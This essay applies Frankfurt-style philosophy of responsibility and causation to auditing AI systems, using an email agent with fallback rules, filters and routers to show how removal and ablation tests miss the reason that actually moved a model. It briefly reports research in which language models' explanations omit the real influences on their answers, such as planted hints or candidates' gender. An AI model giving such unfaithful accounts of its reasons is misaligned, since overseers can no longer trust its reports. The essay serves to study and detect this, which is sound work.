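# Frankfurt Cases, Finks and Backup Mechanisms: Finding the Reason That Moved an AI System

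## Why removing a reason can leave the decision unchanged

The operative reason for a decision is the consideration that actually led the decision-maker to it. Other considerations may have been available, and may have supported the same choice, without influencing it. People who audit AI systems look for operative reasons because a system that reaches an acceptable decision for the wrong reason may decide badly when circumstances change. They usually remove a consideration and check whether the output changes. This method fails when something else would produce the same output in its place. Philosophers of action and causation have studied such cases for half a century, and neural network researchers encountered them much later in their own experiments.

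An email agent is a program that uses a language model to read a company's mail and send messages on instruction. Suppose an employee asks one to send a client file to an outside address. The agent opens the file, finds dates of birth and bank details, and declines because the file contains personal data. If it had found no other reason to refuse, a fallback rule would have made it look the recipient up in a list of approved addresses, and it would have declined because the address is missing. A filter, which is a separate program between the agent and the mail server, also blocks any message carrying a client file out of the company.

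The agent had already declined that day, so it never consulted the list, and the filter never received a message to inspect. Both safeguards were backups that would have produced the same result if the operative reason had been absent. They played the same role as the intervener in Harry Frankfurt's 1969 examples, who is ready to step in but never does.

### The removal test and its false negatives

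The removal test counts a consideration as operative only if removing it from the input and running the system again changes the output. If M(x) is the system's output on input x, and x ⊖ c is the same input with the consideration c removed, this condition is M(x ⊖ c) ≠ M(x).

Suppose a tester strips the dates of birth and bank details from the client file and repeats the request. The agent finds no personal data, so it applies its fallback rule and declines because the address is not on the list. Seeing the same refusal, the tester concludes that the personal data played no part. This is a false negative, because the data caused the refusal in the original run. The agent also declines if the tester approves the address but leaves the data in, or if the tester only switches off the filter. Someone who tries all three removals one at a time therefore rules out every candidate and has no explanation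 for the refusal.

The second run correctly shows that the agent would have declined without the data. Inferring from this that the data did not cause the agent to decline is a mistake, and a program can make it as easily as a person. *A DSEL for Studying and Explaining Causation* (2011) describes a programming language for diagrams of simple on-off neurons and gives a case in which one neuron makes a second one fire. If the first neuron is stopped, the second still fires because a third acts as backup, so a program that looks only for changed outputs misses the true cause.

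Current research on explanations builds the same step into its definitions. In *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) study models that give an answer together with an explanation. They call an explanation complete if no concept it leaves out has a causal effect on the answer, and sound if every concept it credits does have one. If the email agent explains that it declined because the file contains personal data, the explanation is true but unsound by this definition, because removing the data doesn't change the decision. When Luo and colleagues plotted the concepts in a sample of questions about social stereotypes, they marked 25 as unsound for one untreated model, meaning that its explanations credited them much more than their measured effect warranted. Some of those 25 may have had no influence on the answer, while others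 may have influenced it but had a backup that would have produced the same answer, and the measurement cannot distinguish between these cases.

### Why people use the test all the same

The test takes just an edited input and a second query, and it works on a model that outsiders can reach only through a company's interface. The alternative, interpreting the model's internals, is daunting. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark for the reasoning of language models, defends its own behavioural measure by arguing that a truly faithful account would require interpreting things like every activation value inside the model.

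The test also finds real influences when there is no backup reason. Luo and colleagues reproduce an example from earlier work in which GPT-3.5 chose between two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. Over 100 trials, it preferred the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the genders but not the ages, it preferred the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. None of the model's explanations gave gender as a reason, so the test revealed an influence that they had left out.

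Experiments with planted hints give the same kind of result under tighter control. Luo and colleagues used 2,000 multiple-choice questions, each with a passing remark in favour of one option, and selected the cases where adding the remark changed the model's answer to that option. Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.225 and Gemma-4-12B scored 0.120 on a scale where 1 means that every explanation in those cases credits the remark. Someone reading only the explanations would have missed the remark's influence in most of these cases.

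Because language models usually answer with some randomness, testers tend to compare distributions of answers. A common measure is the total variation distance, ½ Σ |pₖ − qₖ|, where pₖ and qₖ are the probabilities of answer k before and after the removal. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for completely different ones. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) erases an object from an image, uses this distance to measure how far the answers shift, and checks whether the explanation mentioned the object. Comparing distributions doesn't help with the email agent, however. If it declines with near certainty both before and after the removal, the distance is close to 0 no matter how often the test is repeated, which wrongly suggests that the removed reason didn't influence the decision.

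The removal can also go wrong. When the researchers manually checked 141 of the edited images, both the edit and its description were correct in 124. Luo and colleagues add that concepts often depend on one another, so deleting one changes the meaning of the remaining text. A client file without names and account numbers may no longer look like a client file, in which case the tester has removed more than one consideration. A changed output after a clean removal is therefore good evidence of influence, but an unchanged output is evidence against influence only if the tester already knows that there is no backup. The test is least reliable on systems with backups, which careful engineers add on purpose.

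### What counts as a reason

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes several things that philosophers call reasons. A justifying reason, more often called a normative reason, is a fact that counts in favour of an action, whether or not anyone acts on it. For example, the fact that a sugar tax will reduce child obesity is a justifying reason for a Chancellor to introduce one. A motivating reason is the consideration someone acts on, and it can be a poor one. A corrupt Chancellor might introduce the same tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. Other reasons only explain an action. Othello's jealousy helps explain why he kills Desdemona, but he acts on the consideration that she has been unfaithful, which is false.

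In the email case, the personal data and the unapproved address both justified declining, but only the data corresponds to a motivating reason. The developers had trained the agent on a privacy policy. This is an explanatory reason because it helps explain the refusal, even though the agent never weighed it.

A person, too, can have two reasons and act on only one. Someone may hoover early in the morning knowing that there will be no time later and that the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour, but do it only because there will be no time later. In 1963, Donald Davidson made this possibility central to his argument that motivating reasons are causes. The person had both reasons and both favoured hoovering, so the one they acted on must differ from the other in having helped cause the action.

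Applied to an AI system, "operative reason" keeps only that causal part. It means information in the system's input or instructions that the system processed and that led to its output. The email agent can have an operative reason without understanding privacy or caring about clients. Freedman and Toni (2026) use a similarly modest notion in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*. They had language models choose between pairs of options, such as two drugs graded on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and fitted a statistical model to the choices. It predicted new choices correctly 80.4% of the time, so the choices followed a stable pattern. But the attribute that the language model named as most important matched the one identified by the statistical model only 61% of the time. Freedman and Toni call the statistical model's answer a reconstruction, not the truth about what drove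 the choice, but the gap is wide enough that a system's own statement of its reason cannot simply replace a test.

Philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs and act for reasons in a fuller sense. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that language agents do, where a language agent is a program that stores goals and plans as sentences and uses a language model to act on them. It finds that many of the leading philosophical accounts of belief and desire, applied consistently, allow such systems to have both. Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, argue the opposite on the grounds that thinkers are by nature rational and that ChatGPT, if it thinks at all, does not respond correctly to its evidence. Their argument depends mostly on the first premise, and *How LLMs might think*, a reply to them, suggests that these models might think in a purely associative way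 that is not rational. Both sides can accept that something in the input led the email agent to decline, which is all the thin notion requires.

### Language models, ablation and chains of thought

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Given "The cat sat on the", it assigns "mat" a much higher probability than "aardvark". *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, by Goldstein and Levinstein, describes the steps. The network turns each token into a long list of numbers, which at first carries information only about that token. The lists then pass through many layers. In each layer, an attention component brings in information from earlier tokens, so the numbers for "sat" can come to reflect that a cat did the sitting. A second component, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), then refines the result. After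 the last layer, the network produces its probabilities. The program picks a token, adds it to the text, and feeds the longer text back in. Training adjusts the network's internal parameters until its predictions are good, and further training makes it useful in conversation.

Each component adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. The total after layer l is zₗ = zₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ, where aₗ is the layer's attention output and mₗ is its MLP output. Later layers take this total as input, so a change in an early layer can alter what a later one contributes.

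In an ablation, a researcher switches off or overwrites one component of a network during a run and measures how the output changes. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, lists the usual replacement values: zero, the component's average over ordinary text, or its value on a different input. For instance, a researcher looking for the components that handle grammatical number can run the network on "The managers", record a component's activity, insert it into a run on "The manager", and see how far the prediction moves from "is" towards "are". An ablation is a removal test on part of the network instead of part of the input. Mueller argues that it has the same weakness as removing part of the input, because testing one component at a time will systematically miss causes when several components would each be enough to produce the effect.

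A chain of thought is the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. The email agent might write that it shouldn't send the file because it contains bank details. Since the program feeds every new token back into the model, this text can affect the answer as well as describe how the model reached it. It can also be incomplete, as the explanations in the hint experiment were.

### Where backups sit and when they act

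Fallback behaviour is part of how the agent itself decides. It takes effect when the input no longer supplies the operative reason, before the agent has given any answer. One example is the approved-address rule, which a tester could find by reading the agent's instructions. Training can also leave a model with a general habit of caution towards outside recipients, which would work the same way even though nobody wrote it down.

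Self-repair happens between the layers of the network, within a single pass through it. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) overwrote the output of one attention layer and found that a later attention layer increased its contribution and partly compensated. Self-repair is triggered by damage to a component. Deleting the bank details from the client file damages no components, so self-repair does not explain why the agent still declines in the removal test. It becomes a problem when a researcher ablates the components that detect personal data and the agent still refuses.

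A downstream filter is outside the model and acts only after the model has produced something to send. It changes the outcome of the agent's decision but not the decision itself, so it matters a lot which output the tester records. Suppose the tester removes the personal data and also approves the address. The agent now agrees to the request and writes the message, but the filter blocks it. The tester can see the change from refusal to consent by reading the agent's reply, but not by checking only the recipient's inbox, which is empty as it was after every earlier run.

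## Frankfurt's cases: an intervener who never acts

Harry Frankfurt devised his idle intervener in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969) to refute the principle of alternate possibilities, now usually called the Principle of Alternative Possibilities (PAP), which says that a person is morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. PAP fits many ordinary excuses. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020), Kurt steals John's lunch in a cafeteria. We would normally blame him, but blame seems out of place once we learn that a bully coerced him or that someone had brainwashed him. But if determinism is true, the distant past and the laws of nature fix everything we do, so perhaps nobody can ever do otherwise. PAP would then have the disturbing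 consequence that nobody is responsible for anything.

### Three men under the same threat

Frankfurt starts with coercion. Jones decides, for reasons of his own, to do something. Someone then threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it, and he does it. This description fits three different men. A stubborn Jones always does what he has decided to do, whatever the consequences, so the threat has no effect on him. A terrified Jones forgets his decision and acts from fear alone. A reasonable Jones would have given in to the threat if he had decided otherwise, but he acts for the reasons that had already persuaded him. Frankfurt thinks the threat excuses only the terrified Jones.

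The removal test gives the following results, if we assume that the terrified man would have stuck to his decision had nobody threatened him.

| | What moved him | If nobody had threatened him | If he had not already decided to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn Jones | His decision | He acts | He does not act |
| Terrified Jones | The threat | He acts | He acts |
| Reasonable Jones | His decision | He acts | He acts |

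Removing one factor at a time gives identical results for the terrified man and the reasonable man, although fear moved one and his own reasons moved the other. Frankfurt concedes that it will be very hard for anyone to know whether the reasonable Jones acted on the threat, on his earlier reasons, or on both. He then asks us to suppose that the answer is clear. He is entitled to do this in a thought experiment about responsibility, but people auditing an AI system have to find the answer.

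### Jones and Black

The reasonable Jones is not yet a counterexample to PAP, because he could have defied the threat and accepted the penalty. Frankfurt therefore replaces the threat with Black, who wants Jones to perform a certain action but would rather not reveal this. Black waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If he sees that Jones is going to decide on something else, he will make Jones decide and act as he wants. He might use hypnosis, a potion or direct manipulation of Jones's brain, and readers may choose any method they think would leave Jones unable to do otherwise. Black can tell what Jones will decide because, for example, Jones's face has always twitched before one kind of decision and never before the other. As it happens, Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing.

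Frankfurt adds that a machine or a natural force could take Black's place. In *Responsibility and Control*, John Martin Fischer makes Black a neurosurgeon who secretly implants a device while removing a tumour from Jones's brain. A computer monitors Jones through the device and will intervene only if he leans towards voting for the Democrat. Jones votes for the Republican without any intervention.

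Frankfurt's argument can be set out as follows:

1. Jones could not have done otherwise, because Black would have made him do the same thing.
2. Black did nothing, and his readiness to step in played no part in bringing about what Jones did.
3. A factor that plays no part in bringing about an act does not help to explain it.
4. A factor that does not help to explain an act has no bearing on who is responsible for it.
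5. Jones would have been responsible if Black had not been there.

It follows that Jones is responsible although he could not have done otherwise, so PAP is false.

Premise 3, the explanatory premise, is the one that matters for finding operative reasons. It doesn't mention blame or freedom, and it applies to a mail program as well as to a voter. Frankfurt supports it by imagining the situation without Black. He argues that we could subtract the circumstances that made it impossible for Jones to do otherwise "without affecting what happened or why it happened".

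His replacement for PAP also depends on why a person acted. It says that a person is not responsible for an act if they did it only because they could not have done otherwise. Holton's lecture notes, *Free Will IX*, contrast this with a version that omits the word "only", which also depends on why the person acted. Frankfurt rejects that version because someone may act both because they had to and because they really wanted to, and may then be responsible.

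### What Frankfurt's argument needs before it applies to the removal test

Frankfurt takes away Black, who plays no part in what Jones does, whereas the removal test takes away the reasons that move Jones. Without Black, Jones does the same thing for the same reasons. Without those reasons, but with Black still in place, Jones does the same thing because Black makes him. A tester who compares only outputs can't tell these two cases apart, because the act is the same in both and only its explanation differs.

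Going from "Jones could not have done otherwise" to "the system would have done the same without this reason, yet the reason moved it" therefore extends Frankfurt's argument. The extension needs a backup that would produce the same output if the reason were removed, and evidence from outside the removal test that the reason produced the output in the original run. The explanatory premise cannot supply that evidence, because it only rules out candidate explanations. Learning that the email agent never consulted its list of approved addresses would tell us that the list does not explain the refusal, but would not tell us whether the bank details do.

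The extension also replaces a claim about ability with a weaker claim about what would have happened. Alvarez (2009), in *Actions, thought-experiments and the 'Principle of alternate possibilities'*, gives the example of a man who went to London by train and would otherwise have gone by coach. He would have gone either way, but it does not follow that he could not have stayed at home. The claim about ability can also be true when the claim about what would have happened is false. Fischer describes an intervener who will destroy the agent's brain if the agent is about to decide on something else. On Fischer's view, this agent cannot do otherwise, because no other action is open to him. But without his reason he would not have done the same thing, because he would have been dead.

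The removal test goes wrong whenever the weaker claim is true. Suppose the email agent's fallback rule failed once in a thousand requests. A defender of PAP could say that the agent was able to send the file, but a tester who removed the personal data would almost certainly still see a refusal. So an objection showing that Jones had some alternative may defend PAP without making the removal test reliable.

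### Flickers of freedom

One way to defend PAP is to find an alternative that Black leaves open. Jones could at least have shown an inclination to vote for the Democrat. Naylor suggested in 1984 that Jones could also have failed to vote for the Republican *on his own*, since the vote would not have been his own doing if Black had stepped in. Fischer calls such alternatives flickers of freedom and argues that they are too slight to matter. If Black had stepped in, Jones would have been a puppet, and it is hard to see how that possibility could make him responsible for what he actually did. Fischer and Mark Ravizza later developed an account of control based on the process that actually ran, rather than on alternatives. Some defenders of PAP reply that a flicker doesn't have to be an alternative action, and that it may matter because it indicates that nothing determined Jones to vote as he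 did.

This dispute is about what responsibility requires. Philosophers who distinguish voting on one's own from voting because of Black already accept that Black explains the vote only if he steps in, so they do not dispute the explanatory premise.

A flicker, even a slight one, can also help identify the operative reason. The email agent gives the same refusal with and without the personal data, but it opens the list of approved addresses only when the data is missing, and a record of the files it opened would show this. That difference is good evidence about why the agent declined, even though few people would base praise or blame on whether a program opened a file.

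### The dilemma defence

Robert Kane, David Widerker and Carl Ginet developed an objection based on how Black predicts what Jones will do. Suppose Black's device stays off because it has detected that Jones is inclined to vote for the Republican. If that inclination determines his vote, libertarians, who believe that we have free will and that it is incompatible with determinism, will deny that he is responsible. If the inclination does not determine his vote, he could still have chosen the Democrat after the device checked. Either way, the example fails to show someone who is responsible and has no alternative.

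Ginet also considers a sign that Jones could have avoided. According to Loutensock's summary in *Ginet's Argument against Frankfurt Cases*, Ginet holds that if Jones knew how to avoid the sign and knew what it meant, he is responsible for letting it occur, but not for the killing that follows. Jones is then responsible for something he could have avoided, as PAP requires.

Fischer answers the objection on the assumption that the inclination does determine the vote. Even if Jones is not responsible in that case, he argues, the fault does not lie with Black, who had no influence on him. Most of Frankfurt's defenders take the other option and try to close off Jones's alternatives without determining his choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out three attempts:

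- Alfred Mele and David Robb dispense with the sign. Black starts a process in Jones's brain that will cause him to vote for the Republican at a certain moment unless he decides to do so on his own at that same moment. He does decide on his own, so the process never causes anything.
- David Hunt imagines that something has blocked every neural pathway that could have led to a different decision. Jones's thoughts happen to take the one open path and never meet a block.
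- Derk Pereboom describes Joe, who is thinking of claiming an illegal tax deduction. Joe can decide against it only if a strong moral reason first occurs to him, and even then he might go ahead. A device will make him claim the deduction if such a reason occurs, but none does. Since one could have occurred at any moment, nothing determined that Joe would cheat.

Critics reply that blocking every other pathway is hard to distinguish from determining the choice, and they make the same complaint about Mele and Robb's case, which also has to block other decisions. Lockie's *Three Recent Frankfurt Cases* (2014) reports widespread acceptance of some combination of the dilemma, the flicker reply and revised versions of PAP, and rejects newer cases by Pereboom and Widerker. According to *Rescuing PAP from Widerker's Brain-Malfunction Case* (2015), Widerker defended PAP for many years but came to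 think it probably false, largely because he accepted that circumstances can make an act unavoidable without doing anything to bring it about.

These philosophers disagree about whether Jones is responsible for his vote and whether he had an alternative. None of them needs to claim that an idle device explains the vote, so the explanatory premise is compatible with all their positions.

The dilemma is much weaker against a deterministic program. Given the same input, parameters and random seed, such a program produces the same output every time, as long as the hardware repeats its arithmetic exactly. The intervener can therefore find out what the program will do by running a copy first. A libertarian may still doubt that a deterministic program can be responsible, and conclude that the email agent deserves neither credit nor blame for protecting the client. But the personal data can still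 have caused the refusal. Similarly, we can know that a hospital's current is coming from the mains while its emergency generator is idle, without knowing whether the wiring is deterministic.

If the seed changes between runs, a tester can only estimate how likely the agent was to decline without the data. This makes it harder to show that there was a backup, but it does not change what caused the original refusal.

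Mele and Robb's example also shows that a backup can run without influencing the outcome. Suppose the email system began checking the recipient's address at the same moment as the agent began reading the file, but used the result only if the agent failed to decline. If the agent declined, the records would still show that the check ran, so an auditor would also have to establish whether the system used the result.

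### Would a forced act be an act?

Alvarez objects to Frankfurt's cases without relying on any view about determinism. She argues that for the cases to refute PAP, Black must be able to make Jones perform the same kind of action that Jones actually performed, in a way Jones cannot avoid. She thinks these requirements conflict, because Jones isn't acting at all unless he keeps enough control to refrain. If an earthquake shakes Jim's limbs exactly as they move when he dances the samba, Jim has not danced. If someone presses another person's finger against a trigger, the one pressing fires the gun. Black could not make Jones decide by manipulating his brain either, because a decision comes from deliberating or responding to a situation, and setting off the corresponding brain events would not make Jones do either. Black could try threats or persuasion instead, but Jones could then refuse.

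If Alvarez is right, Jones could have avoided performing his action and PAP stands. Her argument is about what would have happened under Black's control, so it gives no reason to doubt that Jones's own reasons explain what he actually did.

It does, however, raise the question of what counts as the *same* output. Alvarez distinguishes an action from its result, such as a killing from the death it brings about, and backups can differ in which of these they guarantee. The email agent's fallback rule guarantees the action, a refusal by the agent itself, while the filter guarantees only the result, that the file stays inside the company. The removal test doesn't need to settle Alvarez's stricter question of whether a forced refusal would be a genuine action, because it counts two identical refusals as the same output even if neither is an action in her sense.

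### What to hold fixed

Whether someone could have done otherwise depends partly on which facts we hold fixed. "Tom can't speak French" may mean that he never learned it, or that he speaks it well but is wearing a gag. A defender of PAP might therefore say that, in the sense that matters, we should not hold Black's presence fixed, so Jones could have voted for the other party. Kaiserman's *Alternative possibilities in context* examines and rejects this reply.

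His argument compares two versions of a theft. In one, Ann's kleptomania causes her to steal Cecilia's bag, and she is not responsible. In the other, Ann steals the bag willingly and for her own reasons, but if she had decided not to, her dormant kleptomania would have produced an irresistible desire to steal it. She does seem responsible in this second version, and the two differ only in what caused the theft. A defender of PAP has to hold the kleptomania fixed in the first version, so that Ann could not have done otherwise, and ignore it in the second, so that she could. The kleptomania is part of Ann in both, so the defender cannot justify this difference in treatment simply by setting aside external interveners such as Black.

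Joseph Keim Campbell has proposed that when we ask what someone could have done, we may ignore factors that were causally irrelevant to their act. This rule gives the right verdicts, but Kaiserman objects that it already relies on the causal facts that Frankfurt thought determined responsibility. He compares it to claiming that only people who can walk on Mars are bachelors, and then defining "can" so that it depends on whether someone is an unmarried man. The claim comes out true but does not explain what a bachelor is. Kaiserman's argument thus supports the explanatory premise. He also recalls Frankfurt's explanation that PAP seems so plausible because we accept "I couldn't have done otherwise" as an excuse, and that we accept it because we assume it tells us why the person acted.

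Testers face a similar problem when they try to repair the removal test by switching off the backups first. Suppose one tester approves the recipient's address and then removes the personal data. When the data is removed, the agent switches from refusing to agreeing, which makes the data look like the operative reason. Another tester removes the data first and then approves the address, and now the address looks operative. Each tester has treated the other's candidate as the backup. The order of removal cannot settle which of them is right, so they need independent evidence of what the agent used in the original run.

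### Interveners that act early and interveners that act late

Black might step in before Jones begins to make the wrong choice or after he has begun. In *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* (2000), Vihvelin argues that philosophers had overlooked how much this difference matters. A *conditional intervener* responds when the subject begins to choose or act against the intervener's wishes. In her earliest example, from John Locke, someone carries a sleeping man into a room and locks the door. He wakes to find a friend there and happily stays. The lock would stop him only if he tried to leave. A *counterfactual intervener*, like Frankfurt's original Black, responds to an earlier sign, such as a twitch, and acts before the subject begins the unwanted choice or action.

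Vihvelin thinks that determinism and free will are compatible, but she rejects Frankfurt's argument. She argues that conditional interveners can never refute PAP, because the subject always remains free to begin choosing differently. She grants that they refute a narrower principle, that people are responsible for a particular act only if they could have avoided it. John Wilkes Booth would still be responsible for killing Lincoln if someone had stood ready to force him to do it, but he could have made a different choice.

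Vihvelin's argument about counterfactual interveners uses a bet on a coin. Each morning, Black can predict that evening's toss. If he foresees tails, he fixes the coin so that it must land heads; otherwise he leaves it alone. One evening, after he has left it alone, the fair coin lands heads. Vihvelin says that the person who bet on tails lost fairly, because the chance of tails on that toss was one half. The coin *will* never land tails while Black is at work, but she denies that this means it never *can*. In the same way, an unused power to control Jones does not take away his ability to choose otherwise.

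Holton is not convinced, because when we ask what is possible, we normally hold certain conditions fixed, and if those include Black's presence and intentions, the coin cannot land tails. But he thinks Vihvelin is right that when Black does not intervene, the coin's own disposition to fall fairly produces the result, an idea that philosophers have developed in the literature on dispositions. Vihvelin needs the explanatory premise as much as Frankfurt does, because she defends the fairness of the toss by pointing out that Black did not cause the coin to land heads.

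Her distinction also applies to the safeguards around an AI system. A filter that reads a finished output resembles a conditional intervener, since the model has already chosen what to write. A router, a program that reads each request and decides where to send it, can act as a counterfactual intervener. Suppose the company notices that its email agent tends to agree to send files that contain no obvious personal data. It installs a router that gives a fixed refusal to any request to send such a file to an outside address. The router uses the absence of obvious personal data as a sign of what the agent would do, much as Black uses the twitch. The comparison is imperfect because a router, unlike Black, can make mistakes.

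Both safeguards hide the effect of removing the personal data. If there is only a filter, the agent's own reply still shows the change once the tester has removed the data and approved the address. A router gives the same edited request the fixed refusal without passing it to the agent, so there is no reply to read. To learn what the agent would have decided, the tester has to send it the request directly, which an outsider limited to the company's interface cannot do.

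## Fischer and Ravizza: judging the process that actually ran

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), Fischer and Ravizza introduce their account of control with a driving instructor's dual-control car. Sally steers right because she wants to go right. If she had shown any inclination to go elsewhere, the instructor would have used his own controls to make the car go right, just as it did. Sally has *guidance control* of the car's movement because she guides it. But she lacks *regulative control*, which Fischer and Ravizza's *Precis of Responsibility and Control* (2000) describes as a dual power because it involves alternative possibilities.

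Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, makes the same point with an example that has no instructor. His car's steering is broken, so the car would veer right even if he tried to turn it another way. He only tries to turn right, so the fault never affects where the car goes. He contrasts this with a driver who sends the car right by sneezing or having a seizure, and so causes the movement without guiding it.

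Fischer and Ravizza think guidance control is the only kind of control that responsibility requires. Their theory helps us find operative reasons because it gives us a way to study the process that produced an action while leaving out the backup mechanism.

### Moderate reasons-responsiveness

Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, set out the book's definitions. An agent has guidance control of an action if and only if the action issues from the agent's own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism. By "mechanism" Fischer means roughly the way an action comes about, not a separate object in the agent's head. A mechanism is moderately reasons-responsive if it is regularly receptive to reasons, some of them moral, and at least weakly reactive to reasons.

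Receptivity is the capacity to recognise reasons. A mechanism is *regularly receptive* if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. There are possible scenarios in which there is sufficient reason to do otherwise, the same kind of mechanism operates, and the agent recognises that reason.
2. Those scenarios form an understandable pattern.

Suppose a woman buys a concert ticket for $50. She would have recognised a price of $5 million as a sufficient reason not to buy it, so she meets the first condition. But she would not have recognised a price of $6 million as such a reason. Unless she could explain this difference intelligibly, her mechanism fails the second condition and she is not responsible even for buying the $50 ticket.

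Reactivity is the capacity to turn recognised reasons into choices and behaviour. A mechanism is *weakly reactive* if and only if there is at least one possible scenario in which there is sufficient reason to do otherwise, the same kind of mechanism operates, and the agent recognises the reason and does otherwise because of it. The theory therefore sets a much higher standard for recognising reasons than for acting on them, and under it people can be responsible for carrying on even when they see good reason to stop.

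The mechanism must also be the agent's own, because a surgeon could secretly give someone a mechanism that responds well to reasons. Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, says that people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it. This involves believing, on appropriate evidence, that their choices have effects in the world and that they are fair targets for attitudes such as gratitude and resentment. Alfred Mele objected with the case of Phil, who stops believing in moral responsibility but otherwise seems as responsible as anyone. Phil would not count as responsible on Fischer's account, because he no longer thinks he is a fair target. Fischer replied that he was willing to drop the requirement that agents see themselves as fair targets.

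Ownership matters less for identifying an operative reason. In *Replies*, Fischer and Ravizza (2000) imagine Mary, who supports abortion rights until a surgeon secretly implants the opposite values. They judge that she is not responsible for acting on those values until she has taken responsibility for the new mechanism. Yet if she votes against a candidate the next day, we can still ask whether she did so because of his views on abortion or his views on tax. We can ask the same kind of question about an email agent that has no view of itself.

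### Holding the mechanism fixed

To apply the theory to Jones, who votes Republican for his own reasons while Black's device stays idle, we proceed as follows:

1. Identify the kind of mechanism that produced the vote. Here it is ordinary practical reasoning.
2. Hold that kind of mechanism fixed and set the intervener aside. Black's device would have replaced Jones's reasoning with direct stimulation of his brain, which is a different mechanism.
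3. Vary the reasons. For example, give Jones evidence that the Republican takes bribes.
4. Check whether he recognises the new reasons in an understandable pattern, and whether he acts on at least one of them.

Jones can pass this test even though Black has made sure that Jones will never vote for the Democrat. The imagined scenarios help to specify properties of the process that actually ran, much as an engineer can learn about a bridge by calculating how it would bear loads it will never carry. Fischer stresses that these scenarios do not represent options open to Jones.

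The second step separates this procedure from the removal test, which takes away a reason but leaves the backup free to act. It isn't always obvious what to set aside. In one of Fischer and Ravizza's cases, John sees a child struggling in the sea, believes he could easily save the child, and walks on because he can't be bothered. Sharks that he doesn't know about would have eaten him if he had jumped in. In a second version, the sharks are in a pen, and a man watching John would release them only if he jumped. Fischer and Ravizza hold John responsible for not saving the child in the second version but not in the first. The free sharks are part of the actual circumstances. The penned sharks would have been released only if John had jumped, so Fischer and Ravizza set their release aside, as they do Black's intervention. Fischer reports Carl Ginet's objection that John has no more control over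 the child's rescue in one version than in the other. Fischer replies that their verdict is consistent with the verdicts they give in other cases of failing to act.

A mail server that never accepts attachments resembles the free sharks, and a filter that acts only when it receives a client file resembles the penned ones. If Fischer and Ravizza are right, this difference can affect who is responsible for the file staying inside the company. It doesn't affect why the email agent declined, just as John walks on out of laziness wherever the sharks are.

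### Which reason moved the agent?

The procedure shows that Jones's reasoning can respond to a range of reasons, but not which reason led to his vote. The same problem arises with the person who hoovers early because there will be no time later, rather than to annoy the neighbour. Whichever reason they act on, ordinary practical reasoning produces the hoovering and is equally able to respond to other reasons. They have guidance control in both cases, so knowing that they have it does not tell us which reason they acted on.

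Todd and Tognazzini found a related problem. Tony slaps you to amuse a friend. He can recognise anyone else's pain as a reason not to slap them, but he can't recognise yours. His mechanism is regularly receptive, because he would recognise such reasons in many other situations, and weakly reactive, because he would hold back from slapping another person, Jessica, so as not to hurt her. He therefore has guidance control over slapping you, although he could not have recognised the reason against it. Todd and Tognazzini think it would be unfair to blame him.

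Fischer and Ravizza might reply that Tony's blind spot is too strange to belong to an understandable pattern. But then he would not be responsible for slapping Jessica either, even though he recognises her pain as a reason not to. They might also insist that anyone who recognises one reason of a given type can recognise every reason of that type. Todd and Tognazzini find this appealing, but point out that Tony could be blind to all reasons involving pain and still recognise every other type. They propose an extra condition, *receptivity to the actual reason*, which requires a possible scenario in which the same mechanism operates, the same sufficient reason to do otherwise is present, and the agent recognises it.

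An email agent could have a blind spot like Tony's. Suppose it recognises bank details in every format except the Norwegian one. An auditor who tested it on a hundred files from other countries might conclude that it refused to send a Norwegian client's file because the file contained bank details. But the agent could not have recognised those details, and its fallback rule may have produced the refusal. Testing the agent on the Norwegian details would expose the mistake.

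Even this stricter condition concerns only what a mechanism *can* recognise. To show that a consideration moved the system on a particular occasion, we must also show that the system registered it and that registering it led to the output through the mechanism that ran. If a log recorded that the email agent marked the bank details as personal data before it declined, that would establish that the agent registered the consideration, but the agent could still have declined for some other reason.

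### Is reactivity "all of a piece"?

Fischer and Ravizza require only one scenario for reactivity because they think reactivity is "all of a piece". They argue that if a mechanism can react to one reason to do otherwise, it can react to every such reason. If this is true of AI systems, a tester who has seen a system act on one reason can conclude that it can act on any other reason it recognises.

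Mele's counterexample is Fred, who is so afraid of leaving home that he has not gone out for ten years and even misses his daughter's wedding. He would have left if the house had been on fire, because he fears fire more, so his mechanism is weakly reactive. Mele doubts that Fred is responsible for missing the wedding. Fischer and Ravizza reply that he is responsible but not necessarily to blame. His urge to stay in is strong but not irresistible, so he differs from someone under another person's direct control. They add that his mechanism could have responded even to the reasons he actually had for going.

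Fischer later became more open to a stricter requirement. He suggested "spheres of responsiveness", in which someone who would react only to something as extreme as a house fire is not necessarily responsive enough to be responsible. He thought this was compatible with the original claim, since someone who can react to any reason may still find it very difficult to do so in a particular situation. *Moral Responsibility and Motivational Mechanisms* goes further and argues that responsibility requires much stronger responsiveness than Fischer and Ravizza proposed.

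A programmer can easily write a system that breaks the rule. Suppose the email agent may reverse a refusal only on the chief executive's orders. It reads a client's signed consent, notes in its chain of thought that consent is a good reason to send the file, and still declines. It sends the file when the chief executive orders it to. The agent recognises both reasons but can react to only one. Fischer's point about difficulty doesn't help here, because nothing in the program connects consent to sending.

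Fischer and Ravizza could answer that the agent has two mechanisms, one that handles orders and one that handles consent. But if we divide mechanisms by the reasons they react to, the claim becomes true by definition and no longer supports predictions about untested reasons. So testers should check separately whether a system reacts to each reason that matters.

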